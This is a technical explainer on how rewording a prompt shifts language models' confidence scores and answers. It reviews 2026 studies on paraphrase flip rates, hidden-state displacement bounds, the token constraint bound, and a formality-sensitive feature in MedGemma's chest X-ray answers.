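Even when the answer stays the same, its measured uncertainty can depend on the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of scoring confidence on 11 models. The researchers left each factual question unchanged and varied the instruction around it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The models always took the most probable token. For each question, the researchers kept only the wordings that led to the same answer as the default instruction, and calculated the standard deviation of their confidence scores, which run from 0 to 1.

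On average, the scores changed little. For a score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the standard deviation was 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the dataset. It was 0.05 to 0.07 for P(True), the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is right. The score from a small classifier that reads the model's internal state varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.14.

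A change of 0.05 in probability matters more for confident answers than it seems to. If the probability of a yes/no answer falls from 95% to 90%, the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.47 bits, which could be enough to cross a threshold for human review.

Some individual swings are also much larger than the averages suggest. When asked to name the electrode where oxidation occurs, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "the anode" under all ten instructions, but P(True) was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. The token-based score ranged from 0.72 to 1.00. Part of that range may come from other phrasings of the same answer, such as "anode" without "the", because any probability the model gives them lowers the score for the exact string.

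Stated confidence, a number the model writes down, was among the steadiest scores, with an average standard deviation of 0.014. But the researchers had changed only the instruction for answering, so the later request for a number stayed almost the same. When they reworded that request instead, the standard deviation rose to 0.087. Some of the reworded requests asked for a phrase such as "Highly Likely", which the researchers converted to a number, and the conversion may account for some of the increase.

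These figures leave out the answers that flipped, because Xia and colleagues measured confidence only when a wording kept the default answer. A switch from 95/5 to 5/95 between two answers would therefore not affect their standard deviation. On average, 64% to 88% of the ten wordings, including the default itself, gave the default answer. The share of the other nine that changed the answer ranged from about 14% on TriviaQA to 40% on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects.

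They also sampled ten answers to each question under a single instruction. Stated confidence differed by only 0.03 to 0.08 more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. A model can therefore state nearly the same confidence in two contradictory answers, which helps explain why each can look safe.

### How often paraphrases disagree

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, counted disagreements in 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. The models ran without random sampling. These are the shares of questions on which the original and its paraphrases did not all get the same label:

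| Model | SimpleQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (facts) | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 21% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 26% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8% | 41% | 48% | 27% |

Answers to the factual questions are labelled "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't count as a disagreement. This explains the 8% for the smallest Qwen model on SimpleQA. It answered almost none of these questions correctly, so nearly all its replies got the same label, however much they differed.

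Accuracy again did not reflect most of the changes. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B's answers to the original questions had the same accuracy as a majority vote over its answers to all the wordings, but the two labels differed on 23% of the questions.

Some of the disagreement in the stronger models may come from faulty paraphrases. The researchers repeated the GSM8K test using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent. The share of questions where the original answer differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but stayed near 13% for GPT-3.5. The stricter check reduced the number of paraphrases per question from about eight to seven, which is too small a change to explain the drops. On commercial services, some of the remaining disagreement in long maths answers could be variation that occurs even when the same prompt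 is rerun.

All of these models are at least a year old, but newer ones also flipped on the reworded X-ray questions.

We can't tell from these counts how many flips were confident, because each wording got only one answer. The same is true of an example in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-8B correctly answered E to a multiple-choice maths problem. The researchers then changed the problem's presentation in seven ways, such as putting the options in a table or translating the text into Chinese. The model answered E twice and A three times, and two replies contained no readable answer.

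Bao and colleagues also compared how well such disagreement and entropy track a problem's difficulty, measured by the share of other models that got it wrong. On two sets of maths problems, disagreement across presentations had average rank correlations with difficulty of 0.56 and 0.53. The corresponding figures for entropy, averaged over every token of the written solution, were 0.26 and 0.24.

The entropy of the final answers from repeated runs of the same prompt had correlations of 0.51 on both sets, nearly as high as disagreement across presentations. For difficulty, at least, several runs of one wording were therefore almost as informative as one run of each of several wordings. So token entropy probably did poorly because it was averaged over the whole solution, where many tokens have little to do with the answer.

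### What it costs to measure the between part

The between part compares the probabilities under different wordings, so a user can't calculate it from a single prompt. A user who has those probabilities can already see which answers flip.

Cox and colleagues' results suggest that running several wordings helps identify wrong answers. But choosing the majority answer did little to improve accuracy in Faghih and colleagues' tests. For GPT-4.1, it changed accuracy by +0.1 points on SimpleQA, −1.2 on TruthfulQA, −0.4 on GSM8K and −3.5 on MATH-500.

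A user with many items could also measure on a sample how many flips are near-ties and how many are confident answers that reverse. Suppose a company has 100,000 messages to classify and runs 200 of them under ten wordings each, for 2,000 runs. If most of the flips in the sample are near-ties, output entropy under one prompt should catch most of the flips in the rest. If many are confident reversals, an entropy threshold will miss them, and the company would do better to clarify the instructions or use another model. Measuring this requires access to the model's output probabilities, or several replies per wording with a correction for chance. The result applies only to the kinds of rewording in the sample, since a model that is stable under paraphrases may still flip when the output format changes.

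## How a rewording moves the model's internal state

Output entropy describes a model's answer under one wording, but whether the answer flips also depends on how far a second wording moves the probabilities. Researchers study that movement by looking at the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer.

### The first-order bound

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), called a hidden state, and revises these vectors layer by layer. MedGemma 4B has 34 layers, and each vector has 2,560 numbers. Within each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. After the final layer, the model computes the logits for the next token from the last token's hidden state alone.

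Two wordings of one question produce two hidden states, $h_0$ and $h_1$. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Yang Liu and Chenhui Chu ask how much the log-probability of an answer $y$ can differ between them. If the displacement $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$ is small, the log-probability changes roughly in a straight line:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} \Delta h .$$

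The gradient $\nabla_h$ lists how fast the log-probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives the published bound:

$$\left|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)\right| \le \left\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\right\| \cdot \left\|\Delta h\right\| .$$

If the gradient norm is 0.5 and the displacement is 2, the log-probability changes by at most 1, so the probability changes by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7.

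The change reaches the bound only if the displacement points exactly along the gradient. In 2,560 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a random displacement typically produces about 2% of the maximum change. A large bound therefore doesn't make a large change likely. The bound also depends on the straight-line approximation, so the true change can exceed it when the displacement is large.

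### Displacements in 11 small models

Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the displacement in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2. They used 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and the 12 templates Zhuo and colleagues wrote for ProSA. In Llama 3.2-3B, the displacement between templates grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose through the layers, as it did in the other models.

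They contrast this with an image classifier they trained, which moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they don't group equivalent prompts this way. But they rescaled the image vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The language model's displacement of 70 shows that its vectors weren't rescaled this way, so the two sets of distances aren't comparable.

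Liu and Chu then tested whether the displacement causes the change in the answer. At a chosen layer, they replaced one prompt's hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log-probability of the correct answer had differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of 2.

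If they had replaced every token's hidden state, the rest of the computation would have been identical and the difference zero, so they must have replaced only some of the hidden states, probably just the last token's. The original wording still affected the answer through the others. The bound leaves out this influence except at the final layer.

This also suggests a simpler reason for the growing displacement. If two prompts end with the same token, its vector starts out almost the same in both, and attention then adds information from the rest of each prompt. So the displacement would grow from near zero in any model that uses the whole prompt, whether or not rewording changes its answers.

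The bound is a poor guide to the size of the actual change. When Liu and Chu calculated the bound for digits instead of option letters, it was higher, but the log-probabilities changed less.

They also compared how far seven kinds of edit moved the hidden state. Typing errors usually moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation marks, and then by synonyms for one to three words. Typing errors break familiar words into different tokens, whereas a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Rearranging a template's tokens heavily always moved the hidden state further than rearranging them slightly. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether rearranging tokens moves it further than swapping in synonyms.

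Among the newer models, a synonym in the second half of the template shifted the internal state of the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models more than one in the first half, but the reverse was true of Qwen1.5-4B. The older GPT-2 and Pythia models did not show this change with size.

The bound is somewhat related to instability. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, which measures how often changing the template affects whether the answer is right. But each family has only two or three models. Liu and Chu also found that the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did in nine of the 11 models. Templates may still change few answers, because a template that raised the logits of A, B, C and D equally would add to the variation without changing the answer.

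### A condition for flips

Liu and Chu bound the change in one log-probability. A condition for flips takes one further step, which is not in their paper. For a yes/no question, let $m(h) = \log \pi(\text{yes} \mid h) - \log \pi(\text{no} \mid h)$ be the log-odds margin, and let $G = \|\nabla_h m(h_0)\|$ be the length of its gradient. The same argument gives $|\Delta m| \le G\,\|\Delta h\|$. The answer flips only if the margin passes through zero, so to first order no flip can occur while

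$$|m(h_0)| > G\,\|\Delta h\| .$$

Here are some examples with a gradient norm of 0.5:

| Margin | Probability of the answer | Displacement | Largest change in margin | Can the answer flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3 | 1.5 | no |
| 2 | 88% | 6 | 3 | yes |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.25 | no |
| 0.4 | 60% | 3 | 1.5 | yes |

The 88% answer has lower entropy than the 60% answer (0.53 bits versus 0.97), but it can flip at a displacement of 6, while the 60% answer cannot flip at 0.5. Entropy depends on the margin, on the left of the inequality, but not on the displacement.

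The gradient here has to be the gradient of the margin. With two options, the gradient of the answer's log-probability is only $1-p$ times as long, where $p$ is the answer's probability. For an answer at 99%, it is one hundredth as long. The published bound can therefore be small for a confident answer even when a rewording could flip that answer.

At the final layer, the condition is exact. The model computes each logit as the dot product of the hidden state and a fixed vector for that token, so the margin is $(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$ and its gradient, $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$, is the same for every question. Whether an answer flips depends only on the original margin and the movement along this direction. The condition still guarantees little when displacements are large. With a gradient norm of 0.5, a displacement of 70 could change the margin by up to 35, which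 is enough to flip almost any answer, but the actual change depends on the displacement's direction.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested the same idea by changing the model and leaving the text alone. Felicio compared 19 models with 802 altered copies, most of them compressed by rounding or removing weights. A model's choice of next token flips when the alteration shifts the top two tokens towards a tie by more than their margin. For small shifts that are unrelated to the margins, this gives

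$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac12\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g| ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$ is the average size of the shift and $\rho(0)$ is the density of margins near zero. If that density is 0.1 per unit of margin and the average shift is 0.2, about 1% of choices flip. The factor of one half reflects shifts that move away from the tie. In Felicio's measurements, a median of 50.4% of shifts moved towards it.

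For a given model and text, nine unrelated ways of altering the model produced nearly the same flip rate when they shifted its probabilities by the same amount. Rewordings may behave differently because the shifts they cause can be one-sided, as they were when van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions for moral verdicts.

### The token constraint bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure of how large an internal shift an answer can withstand. They call it the token constraint bound and calculate it at the final layer, mainly for Llama 3.1-8B. Let $o_i$ be the probability of token $i$, $w_i$ the fixed vector that produces its logit, and $\mu = \sum_j o_j w_j$ the average of these vectors, weighted by probability. The bound is

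$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|^2}} .$$

The denominator measures how fast the probabilities change as the hidden state moves. The tolerance $\epsilon$, set to 1, is how much the whole list of probabilities may change.

If only "yes" and "no" have any probability, and their vectors are a distance $d$ apart, the formula reduces to $\delta = \epsilon / \left(\sqrt2\,p(1-p)\,d\right)$. The smallest shift that can flip the answer is $|m|/d$. With $\epsilon$ and $d$ both equal to 1, the two compare as follows:

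| Probability of the answer | Entropy (bits) | Token constraint bound | Smallest shift that can flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 71 | 4.6 |

In this case, the token constraint bound ranks answers the same way entropy does, with the most certain answers as the most stable. But a shift smaller than the bound can still flip an answer. The 99% answer has a bound of 71, yet a shift of 5 in the worst direction would flip it. Liu and colleagues use the bound mainly to compare prompts, so its absolute size matters less to them.

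They compare the bound with the effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i o_i^2$, rather than with entropy. Both measure how spread out the probabilities are. The effective vocabulary size is 1 when the model is certain of one token and 100 when the probability is split evenly among 100. Over 309 varied prompts, its correlation with the bound was 0.95, so the bound tended to be higher when the model was less certain, which is the opposite of the pattern in the table.

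The reversal arises when the probability is spread over many tokens. An even split among 100 tokens has about seven times the bound of an even split between two, if the token vectors are equally far from their average. Each probability is so small that the distribution as a whole hardly changes, but a very small shift can still change which token ranks first, so a high bound doesn't mean that the answer is stable. On 360 prompts where the model was confident, the correlation was only 0.08 with effective vocabulary size but 0.62 with the logit margin. Those prompts are closer to ordinary classification, where a few labels share most of the probability.

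Unlike entropy, the bound also depends on the positions of the token vectors. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues moved the vectors of ten rival tokens towards or away from the leading token's vector without changing any probabilities. In 90% of prompts, the bound rose when the rivals moved closer and fell when they moved away. But a yes/no classifier uses the same two tokens for every item, so their positions can't help rank one item against another.

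The comparison with perplexity is more favourable. For a single answer token, perplexity is low when the model gives that token a high probability. Liu and colleagues chose prompts by each measure and then varied them slightly, for example by paraphrasing the question or reordering the solved examples:

| How they chose the prompts | Accuracy | Worst accuracy after small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55% | 25% |
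| Low perplexity | 70% | 40% |
| High token constraint bound | 72% | 65% |

The bound may not account for all of this gain. In a related test on ambiguous questions, the revised prompts also raised the average logit margin from 1.5 to 4.0, which could explain the improved stability. Because these tests compare prompts, they don't identify which items will flip under a given prompt.

An answer can have a high bound and still be wrong. In one maths problem, adding the irrelevant remark that a worker named Felix works seven days a week changed the model's answer from right to wrong and raised the bound from 8 to 47. A high bound also didn't prevent a misleading example from changing an answer. Asked whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a model gave "No" a probability of 98%, and this answer had the highest bound of the four prompts compared. After the model saw a solved example claiming that 5.21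 is greater than 5.8, it gave "Yes" a probability of 85%.

### Which rewordings flip X-ray answers

PSF-Med allows a comparison of different kinds of rewording. Sadanandan and Behzadan paired 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam with 92,856 paraphrases. GPT-5-mini accepted a paraphrase only if its correct answer would match the original's for every possible X-ray, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same judgment on 458 of 500 pairs. Depending on the model and the collection, between 3% and 37% of paraphrases flipped the answer. The type of paraphrase also made a large difference:

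| Type of paraphrase | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | "cardiomegaly" becomes "enlarged heart" | 6–8% |
| Sentence structure | active voice becomes passive | 10–15% |
| Close to negation | "Is there X?" becomes "Can X be identified?" | 25–35% |

These figures are probably close to both the share of questions that flip and the share of pairs that flip, because the counts suggest that each question has roughly one paraphrase of each type at most. The paraphrase types share many original questions, so differences in the original entropy are unlikely to explain why one type flips answers about four times as often as another.

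The figure for rewordings close to negation may be too high. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the judge rejected 93.3% of negation-pattern paraphrases, but they also report that 16,714 of the accepted paraphrases are of this type. For both numbers to be right, there must have been about 249,000 candidates of this type, but six paraphrases per question would give only 161,000 across all types. Some of the flip rates may therefore include paraphrases that the judge later removed because they changed the question.

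The researchers also tested whether the similarity between two wordings predicts flips. They measured similarity with BioClinicalBERT, a separate model that turns medical text into vectors. Pairs whose answers flipped had an average similarity of 0.966, compared with 0.969 for pairs whose answers didn't. The correlation between similarity and flipping was −0.09, so similarity accounts for less than 1% of the variance in flipping. The researchers had kept only very similar pairs, which probably weakened the correlation.

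Across the five types of paraphrase, the reported correlation between average distance and flip rate is 0.89, but the published averages give 0.79. The positive correlation depends entirely on the negation type, which has both the largest distance and the highest flip rate. Without it, the correlation over the other four types is −0.70. These correlations don't test the first-order account directly, because distance in BioClinicalBERT may not match the displacement inside the model that answers the question.

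### A feature that responds to formal wording

To see what changes inside MedGemma 4B when an answer flips, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 flips on questions from the Boston hospital. This set, FlipBank, is separate from the PadChest questions on which they tested entropy. They call the cases "high-confidence" because they were confident that a flip had occurred. Each case had to have two wordings with a similarity above 0.95 and two unambiguous, opposite answers, but the model did not have to be confident in either answer.

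They analysed the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Researchers call these components features, and they work out what a feature represents by comparing the inputs that activate it. The autoencoder for layer 17 has 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active on a typical token. Across FlipBank, feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most between the two wordings. These are its activations for some questions:

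| Question | Activation of feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 |
| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
| "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 |
| "Big heart?" | 23 |

The feature seems to respond to formal wording rather than to the word "evidence". Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the feature makes the model less likely to answer yes. This fits MedGemma's opposite answers about a pneumothorax, where it answered no to the more formal question. But at least one flip goes the other way, with the model answering no to "Does this show atelectasis?" and yes to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?"

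The change in the feature correlated with the change in margin (0.71). To test for causation, the researchers subtracted the feature's change from the hidden state of the reworded question and changed nothing else. This restored 45% of the margin on average, but reversed only 23 of the 158 flips (15%). In 43 cases, it restored less than a quarter of the margin.

Restoring almost half of a shift often isn't enough to reverse a flip. The average amount restored was 1.31, so the rewordings must have shifted the margin by roughly 2.9. If a margin fell from 1.5 to −1.4, for example, the probability of yes would drop from 82% to 20%. Adding back 1.3 would bring the margin to −0.1, so the answer would still be no.

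As a check, the researchers made the same change to 158 questions whose answers had not flipped, and the margin moved by only 0.03. This is a weak control if the feature had barely changed in those cases, because there would have been little to subtract. A better control comes from their attempt to prevent flips, in which they turned features off for every question. These are the results for the Boston questions, where a flip means that at least one paraphrase changed the answer:

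| Change | Questions that flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Another feature of similar strength off | 15.4% | 78.1% |
| Questions rewritten to a fixed template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Feature 3818 off and fixed template | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Turning off feature 3818 prevented almost a third of the flips, while turning off the comparison feature had almost no effect. On PadChest, turning off feature 3818 reduced the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%. It also made the model slightly more likely to change its answer when the researchers removed the image, so the model didn't become more consistent by ignoring the X-ray.

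Rewriting questions to a template should prevent every flip if all wordings of a question become identical. It prevented only about a fifth of flips, probably because the rewriting program often failed to recognise the medical finding in at least one wording. The program left 12% of questions unchanged.

Turning off feature 3818 reduced flips most for rewordings close to negation, from 28.4% to 17.6%. This test used 4,407 Boston questions, more than the 3,266 in the final benchmark, so it probably included paraphrases that the judge later rejected. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the model no longer responding to real changes in meaning.

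Feature 3818 predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.76. For the same untuned model, output entropy had an AUROC of only 0.518 on a smaller set of questions from the same hospital. The comparison is rough, but it supports the idea that many of this model's flips come from large shifts caused by framing rather than from narrow margins. But if the prediction depends on the feature's change between two wordings, a user couldn't make it from one prompt.

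The feature analysis covers one model, MedGemma, and its main experiments cover one layer. Even there, turning off any one of four other features reduced the flip rate by at least 18%. Different models also tend to flip on different questions. Across pairs of models, the correlation in which questions flipped averaged 0.07. A feature that explains some of MedGemma's flips may therefore have no counterpart in another model, or may affect different questions there.

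Single features may also have less influence on other tasks. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studies yes/no questions about cause and effect. Pushing the hidden state along a single direction related to the answer did not flip the model's output, but replacing the whole hidden state at a layer with one from a matched question flipped it in about 57% of cases.
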